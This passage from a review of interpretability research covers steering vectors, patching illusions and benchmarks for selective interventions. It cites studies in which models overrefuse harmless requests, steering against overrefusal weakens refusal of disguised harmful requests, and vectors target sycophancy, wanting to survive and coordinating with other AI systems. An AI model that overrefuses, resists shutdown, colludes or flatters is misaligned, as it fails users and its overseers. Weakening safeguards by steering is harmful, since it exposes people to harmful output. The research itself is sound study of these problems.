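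The researchers then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the first version of the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases. But only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the successful edit had used, so two quite different changes to the activations led to similar answers.

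#### Steering at the model's own scale

The next experiments used ordinary word tasks and models without additional training. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples with the answers shuffled, so in the translation task "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Shih and colleagues tested whether an intervention could restore the correct answer for a new word.

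As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from a prompt with correct examples, and repeated this at every remaining layer. This made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They set its average effect to 1 and measured the other interventions against it:

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
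| Function vector at natural scale | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Natural scale means the distance between the model's activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore didn't work by recreating the activation the model reaches with correct examples.

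The last two rows of the table are not independent evidence. At this early layer, the model may still hold the task in the tokens of the examples and not yet at the last token. If so, copying the natural activation at the last token would do nothing, and there would be no reason for a natural-sized push there to work either. The experiment shows that steering at this layer and token is artificial, but the model could have a natural representation of the task elsewhere.

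For all 14 vectors tested, subtracting the added vector at a later layer removed its effect, unless the subtraction came late in the network. So the model was not quickly turning the added vector into a separate, lasting state.

#### Other vectors of the same length

Such a large push might work in many directions, so the researchers compared the function vector with others of equal length:

| Direction | Qwen | Llama |
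|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Natural change on the same prompt | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the function vector for the task had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, three other directions matched or beat it. Two of them came from the same task, since they measure how correct examples change the activations, so their effect is unsurprising and doesn't count against specificity to the task. But the third, the vector for another task, had the largest effect of all, which does count against specificity.

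The contrast may not reflect a general difference between Qwen and Llama. Each model had its own task, layer and steering strength, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

#### Remapped labels

Shih and colleagues also had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels, 0 and 1, and varied which one stood for the right answer. Let g₀ be how far steering moves the model towards label 0 when label 0 is right, and g₁ the same movement when label 1 is right. Then

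S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2.

S measures the part of the effect that follows the right answer, and T measures the part that stays with label 0 whichever answer is right. A vector that moves the model one unit towards the right answer gives g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. A vector that always promotes label 0 by one unit gives S = 0 and T = 1.

In Qwen, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09. These values imply g₀ = −1.41 and g₁ = −0.77, so steering moved the model towards label 1 whichever label was right. In Llama, S was −0.25 and T was 0.23, so steering had almost no average effect when label 0 was right but moved the model towards label 0 when label 1 was right. Without steering, both models usually followed the assigned labels.

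These results show that the vectors don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer". They are weaker evidence about whether the vectors represent the tasks themselves, because a vector that helps a model produce Spanish words could represent translation and still not help the model choose between two arbitrary labels.

### The dispute over misleading directions

The worry that an intervention might create the mechanism it seems to find is older. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised it about subspace patching, which replaces one part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. For a single direction v of length one, the new activation is

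h′ = h + (p′ − p)v,

where p and p′ are the projections of the original and the other activation onto v.

One example is a tiny network that copies its input. An input x gives three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first hidden value is disconnected, because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

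For an input of 1, h = (1, 0, 1). We patch from an input of 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives h′ = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But the third value, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The output changed because the patch added part of the difference in the first value, which is disconnected, to the second, which is normally dormant.

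Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction inside one MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, whereas patching the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly increased it. The hidden activation has 3,072 entries but the MLP's output has only 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in these dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

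A direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the preference by 141%, which reversed it on average, and by 128% after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching can find real representations, but that it needs supporting evidence and is safer in the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They argued that real representations will often have a disconnected part, because activations vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also considered the MLP result a failure to find anything, because patching the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had preferred the 47% figure because several components may each contribute part of a signal.

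Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue in their reply that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a real representation. In the tiny network, the direction the network actually uses is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the shortened vector to length one, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the direction passes. The misleading direction passes too, because the network has a single output, and removing the disconnected part turns every direction that affects it into a multiple of (0, 2, 1). We therefore can't tell from the tiny network whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

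Later papers mostly treat the problem as real but disagree about how common it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. Some of these differences are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways while still producing the behaviour the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gave models extra pathways that had no effect on ordinary test prompts, so that researchers could check whether their methods detect interventions that activate these pathways.

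One precaution is to avoid choosing directions for their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, and patches them in the residual stream. By the same reasoning, difference-in-means vectors should be less prone to this problem than vectors trained by gradient descent to produce a behaviour. The trained vectors' higher AxBench scores show that they control the output better, but are only weak evidence that the model itself uses those directions.

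An intervention at natural scale can still create a state that no input can produce. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations. In the tiny network, the full difference is (4, 0, 4), with a length of 5.7, while the patch that creates the impossible state and misleads is (2, 2, 0), with a length of 2.8. The paper therefore compares patching a direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, some of that effect may come from the intervention itself. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 needs some caution, because patching the whole activation reduced the model's preference by 124%, less than patching the direction did.

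### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, separates three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. The paper uses refusal as an example:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
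|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| A particular change makes the model refuse a prompt that had jailbroken it | This change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

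Most steering studies provide the second kind of evidence, which shows that steering with a vector changes what the model does. It is a stronger claim that the model computes with the vector as a variable, because later steps must also use its value as the concept requires.

Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, we can't tell whether an intervention promotes "expected" or "the letter B" until someone swaps the letters. Collecting more data from the same test makes the estimated effect more precise but doesn't rule out either explanation.

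If a vector reliably reduces harmful answers in the conditions where people will use the model, it may be all a developer needs, whether or not the model has a variable for harm. But without such a variable, there is little reason to expect the same effect in new conditions, so the developer has to test those directly.

The state-tracking experiment supports the stronger claim, that the intervention changes the concept, because the researchers knew the rule for each move and could calculate what should follow from an edited value. The arithmetic swaps in Claude pass a similar test, since the same replacement number led to different answers depending on the steps that remained. Nobody has an exact rule for concepts such as honesty or harm, but a researcher can still write down in advance how the model's answers on several different tasks should change. For example, if a vector makes a model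 treat a request as harmful, the model should refuse it more often, rate it as more dangerous, and choose it when asked which of two requests to report. If only the refusals increase, the vector affects refusal rather than the model's concept of harm.

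## What else changes when one concept is changed?

A selective intervention changes the intended concept and nothing else. Closely related concepts are the hardest case, since a model may store them together.

### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for related concepts, still in use, in which an intervention must change one attribute of an entity and leave its other attributes unchanged. The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

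Experimenters first use each method to look for the part of the activations that encodes the attribute, usually at the last token of the city's name. They then run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy the value of that part into a run about Paris. If that part encodes only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

The Cause score is the share of trials in which the targeted attribute takes Tokyo's value. The Iso score, for isolation, is the share in which the other attributes keep their Paris values. The final score is their average:

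Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

An intervention that does nothing scores about 50%. Its Cause is near zero, and its Iso is near 100% because the test mainly uses questions that the model answers correctly without intervention. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5% on entities held out from training, and SAE features scored 48.6%, both lower than doing nothing.

The best method used gradient descent to learn a subspace from examples of what should change and what should stay the same. It scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts. Training only on what should change gave lower scores of 56.5% and 57.3%, respectively. These figures are for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, so they are now dated.

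Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude, but language and continent could be changed separately. All five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself entangles them. But all five searched the same token position, so the attributes might be easier to separate at other positions.

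It isn't always obvious what should stay the same when a concept is changed. When the Claude experimenters swapped France for China, they counted it as a success if the language changed too. RAVEL counts it as a failure if changing Paris's country to Japan also changes its language to Japanese. Both rules make sense, because the first experiment replaces a country and the second changes one fact about a city. But if a model works out a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language, and RAVEL would penalise an intervention that worked properly.

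### Later results on the same test

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the city questions to two 2024 models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layer in Gemma, a supervised subspace gave the right answer in 85% of trials for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country. SAE features reached 72%, 59% and 56%. Selecting individual entries of the raw activation did about as well as SAE features for continent and language and better for country, so the SAE gave no advantage.

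Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a hypernetwork to read a description of an attribute and choose both the tokens and the subspace to change. It raised the average score in Llama-3-8B, another 2024 model, from 76.0% with the earlier best method to 84.7%. The two parts of the score were:

| Entity type | Cause, earlier method | Iso, earlier method | Cause, HyperDAS | Iso, HyperDAS |
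|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 93.9% |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0% | 93.5% | 55.4% | 95.1% |
| Occupations | 50.7% | 88.1% | 50.4% | 99.1% |
| Physical objects | 85.0% | 97.9% | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| Verbs | 74.3% | 79.6% | 93.0% | 98.9% |

HyperDAS leaves other attributes unchanged at least 93% of the time for every entity type, but it makes the intended change only about half the time for laureates and occupations.

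A hypernetwork could also get a high score without separating the attributes. If its input includes the part of the prompt that shows which attribute is being asked about, it can intervene when that attribute is the target and do nothing otherwise, which would look perfectly selective. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork.

The researchers also tested a stricter version that made the hypernetwork read a concept from and write it to the same kind of place, as it should if the concept has a definite location. The average fell to 76.9%, barely above the earlier method. Most of the improvement therefore depends on reading an attribute at one position and writing it at another. This gives some weight to their warning that a powerful method may inject information into a model instead of finding what is there.

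*SAEBench* (2025) turned RAVEL into a standard test for SAEs, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran that test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the Cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. The combined score is the average of Cause and Iso, so when Cause rose, Iso must have fallen by almost the same amount. The interventions therefore struck a different balance between the two from run to run, which the combined score doesn't show.

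### Side effects that appear under new conditions

RAVEL measures side effects on neighbouring facts. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked at neighbouring behaviours. They use the word "specificity" for what is called selectivity here, and distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target.
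- Robustness specificity means that it still preserves this related behaviour when conditions change, including when someone is trying to mislead the model.

The main example is overrefusal. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The aim is to make the model answer these requests while preserving a related behaviour, its refusal of harmful ones. The robustness test checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests written to get around its safeguards.

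Goyal and Daumé used five methods to steer four models from 2024, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector obtained from a difference in means, a probe or one of two kinds of training. The fifth ablates a vector for overrefusal after removing the part that overlaps with genuine refusal. In the main experiments, the training data for the four methods that add a vector also included refusals of harmful requests.

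On new harmless requests from the dataset used to build the vectors, all 20 combinations of model and method raised the answer rate, by 4 to 32 percentage points. On a second, harder set of harmless requests, 18 combinations raised it, but one of the trained vectors lowered it by 21 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 points in Qwen2.5-7B. General abilities mostly held up. Only one combination had a statistically significant loss, of 29 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three others lost 7 or 8 points on the same test, differences that were not statistically significant but may still be real.

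Refusal of openly harmful requests also held up fairly well, changing by 5 points or less in 16 combinations and falling by 7 to 10 points in the other four. Under adversarial conditions, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations, significantly so in 19. The method designed to preserve genuine refusal did no better than several of the others.

Goyal and Daumé found that, in Qwen, disguised harmful requests produced activations closer to those for harmless requests than openly harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could therefore also affect disguised harmful requests. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a two-dimensional projection at one layer.

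Steering models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory produced the same pattern. The models still answered correctly from memory when there was no passage, but irrelevant passages misled them more often.

The contrast is partly due to how the researchers chose the steering strength. For overrefusal, they picked the value that best separated harmless requests from openly harmful ones, which protects behaviour only on openly harmful requests. Using adversarial requests as well when choosing the strength might help, although Goyal and Daumé doubt that this would carry over to new kinds of attack.

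### Steering within a limit on damage

Raj set an explicit limit on how much ability a model could lose. The study used contrastive activation addition, the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). It steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, for a total of 56 cases. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to survive, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems.

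For each case, Raj first chose the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour. The strength was then the one with the largest effect that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests, covering knowledge, science and common sense, within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The rule was cautious. On every test, the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy had to stay within the limit, and if no strength qualified, the model went unsteered. Raj then fixed these settings and repeated all the measurements on new questions:

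| Limit on loss | Cases with any steering | Behaviour still moved | Losses still within the limit | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out cases in which the rule chose no steering. Out of all 56 cases, the 1-point limit produced 9 usable interventions (16%), while the 3-point limit produced 40 (71%). At the 3-point limit, 8 of Mistral's 14 cases passed, compared with 12 of Qwen's 14.

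The low pass rate at 1 point doesn't necessarily mean that steering did much damage. Suppose an intervention has no true effect on accuracy but changes 8% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.08/1,500), or about 0.7 percentage points. The lower confidence bound is at least 1.2 points below the measured change, so this harmless intervention would fail a 1-point limit more often than not. It also has to pass on all three tests. Raj acknowledges that failures at the strict limit may reflect statistical uncertainty as much as real losses.

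#### Were the effects due to the vectors?

Raj compared each of the 109 distinct interventions with three sets of 20 null directions. The first set was random with the same length as the tested vector. The second came from shuffled labels. The third was random again, but matched by KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours. This table gives the share of interventions that beat the 97.5th percentile of each set:

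| Model | Interventions | Average gain | Random, same length | Shuffled labels | Random, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23 | 0.168 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 0.088 | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral | 30 | 0.163 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 24 | 0.081 | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |

The gain is the average change in the probability of the intended answer. The null directions had gains close to zero in every model, all between −0.011 and 0.014.

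Each set has only 20 null directions, so the 97.5th percentile falls between the two highest results, and an extra null direction would exceed it 5–10% of the time. The tested vectors exceeded it far more often, even when compared with the shuffled-label directions in Llama 3.1, which can retain much of the original vector.

The comparison by KL divergence is the most direct evidence on selectivity because it measures how much an intervention changes its target behaviour for a given disturbance on prompts about other behaviours. The tested vectors usually changed their target behaviour much more than random directions matched for disturbance, so the disturbance doesn't fully explain their effect. That result is less certain in Mistral, where the matching failed for 18% of the random directions.

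### Losses on tests that nobody protected

Raj then tested the interventions chosen under the 3-point limit on two tasks not used to select them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the limit Raj had set for the protected tests.

Most of the individual mathematics results are uncertain. With only 64 problems, a 10-point drop means six or seven more wrong answers, and the confidence interval included zero in 42 of the 56 cases. The average is more reliable, but the 56 cases aren't independent tests because they all use the same 64 problems. Stronger interventions tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for mathematics and 0.82 for the loss in predicting text.

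Mathematics performance may have dropped more because of the type of task. In the protected tests, a model only has to choose between given answers, whereas a mathematics problem requires several steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. Broad ablation of the J-space in Claude also did more harm to performance on most tasks that required longer writing.

Nor did control over multiple-choice answers reliably carry over to free text. Raj had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model (GPT-5.6 Sol) scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

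| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

In Raj's study, only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal worked, but steering towards it did not, and the models hallucinated slightly more whichever way Raj steered them. No human checked the judge's scores. Gao and colleagues had also found that a sycophancy vector affected written answers while a refusal vector failed to increase refusals.

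The table omits some of the worst damage. In Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of the 24 steered towards hallucination did not finish within 4,096 tokens. Raj removed these prompts from that model's comparison, so the judge never scored the unfinished answers.

The effect also weakened when the subject changed. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either language research or politics and tested them on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, convincingly in 9 of them. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of that effect when tested on the other. The hallucination vectors transferred better, working in 7 of 8 cases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

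### Is there a method without the trade-off?

Raj tested one steering method, and others might do less damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on 500 concepts from the same source as AxBench's. It measured their effects on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal in Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

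Increasing the strength of an intervention generally increased both concept expression and side effects. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The methods included FLAS, which had beaten prompting on AxBench, but AxBench measures side effects only in fluency and instruction following. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent tended to offer a better trade-off between expression and side effects than methods that use simple averages.

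This overall result depends on how Yang and colleagues weight the different side effects, and someone who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently. They also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which may not suit every method. The more resource-intensive tests, including mathematics and refusal, cover only 50 of the 500 concepts.

Yang and colleagues also changed the language of the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The concept often appeared in the answers about as strongly as before, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. Similarly, in the overrefusal study, steering usually still worked in new conditions, but its side effects grew. Measuring only efficacy in the new conditions would not have revealed this problem in either study.

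### Can vector similarity predict side effects?

Predicting side effects from the vectors alone would save researchers a lot of testing. In the simplest linear account, concepts with orthogonal vectors shouldn't interfere with each other.

Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the effect on the other six. Testing these 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. Every steering vector was 20% as long as the typical activation at its layer.

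Vectors with a higher cosine similarity tended to push each other's behaviours in the same direction, but the rank correlation was only 0.290. The relationship is unlikely to be chance, because when Raj reassigned the names of the seven behaviours in all 5,040 possible ways, the true assignment gave the highest correlation. But it is too weak to be much use for prediction, since it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

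The similarity between two vectors was even worse at predicting the size of a side effect. Raj ignored the signs and tested whether more strongly aligned or opposed vectors had larger effects on each other. The correlation was 0.042, indistinguishable from zero.

There is a simple reason why orthogonal vectors can interfere. For a small push of size c along vᵢ, the effect on the score for behaviour j is approximately

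c (gⱼ · vᵢ),

where gⱼ is the direction in which that score rises fastest. A difference-in-means vector vⱼ points along the difference between two sets of activations, and nothing guarantees that this is the same direction as gⱼ. Suppose vⱼ is (1, 0) and gⱼ is (0.6, 0.8). Steering along vⱼ then raises the score by 0.6c. Steering along a second behaviour's vector, (0, 1), raises it by 0.8c, although the two vectors are orthogonal. The side effect is larger than the intended effect, and the cosine between the vectors gives no warning of it.

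Side effects depended more on the depth of the steered layer than on similarity. They averaged about 0.036 at 42% of a model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. The intended effects in the main study averaged 0.124, though at various strengths. Steering also tends to work best at 42% depth. In the two Llama models and Mistral, 15 of the 21 layers that Raj had chosen for their effect on the target behaviour lie there. Choosing a layer only for that effect may therefore increase side effects on other behaviours.

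### One direction for many judgments

So far, an effect on a second behaviour has counted as a side effect. It could also mean that the researcher named the vector too narrowly.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, including one on whether abortion should be legal. At layer 28, the first principal component of the activations accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and an activation's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision.

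Steering along this component changed the model's ratings of value statements, as expected. It also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative, although the researchers had not used that task to find the component. When the model chose between two words in a neutral context, steering shifted its choice between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" (slope 0.80) but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana" (slope 0.03).

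The same direction also affected judgments of fact. Lu and colleagues asked the model to reason first and then answer questions about alphabetical order and general knowledge. When they steered against the truth, the model gave more wrong answers and often invented reasons for them. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by saying that "i" comes before "h". They call the direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine what the model treats as good with what it accepts as true. They found a similar axis in the middle layers of all eight models they examined.

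The paper builds a separate axis for truth from simple claims about the order of letters, and finds that the claims' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.995. This is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it looks. True and false claims form two groups, so if both axes separate the groups widely, the correlation will be close to one even when the axes point in quite different directions. The steering results are better evidence, because they show that a direction found in one kind of judgment affects the others.

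A developer who wanted to change only a model's values would see the effect on facts as poor selectivity. Lu and colleagues see it as evidence of a single, broader concept, something like endorsement. Both descriptions fit the steering results because they differ over what the vector was supposed to do.

A third possibility is that the direction promotes favourable answers such as "yes", "positive" and "correct". The word-pair experiment fits this explanation as well as endorsement. The invented reasons count against this explanation to some extent, because the model wrote them before its answer. A clearer test would be to tell the model to answer "no" when a claim is true and "yes" when it is false. A vector for endorsement should then make "no" more likely, whereas a vector for favourable words should make "yes" more likely.

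Even if the direction does represent endorsement, the model may also have narrower directions for truth and for value. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, so this method tends to find whatever many judgments have in common, and steering along it can't rule out narrower directions. A test like RAVEL's could look for them by training one intervention to change whether the model accepts a claim without changing how desirable it rates the claim, and another to do the reverse. If several methods failed on this pair, as they did on a city's country and language, that would be much stronger evidence that the model can't judge the two separately. If they succeeded, the shared axis would be a poor choice for changing only one.
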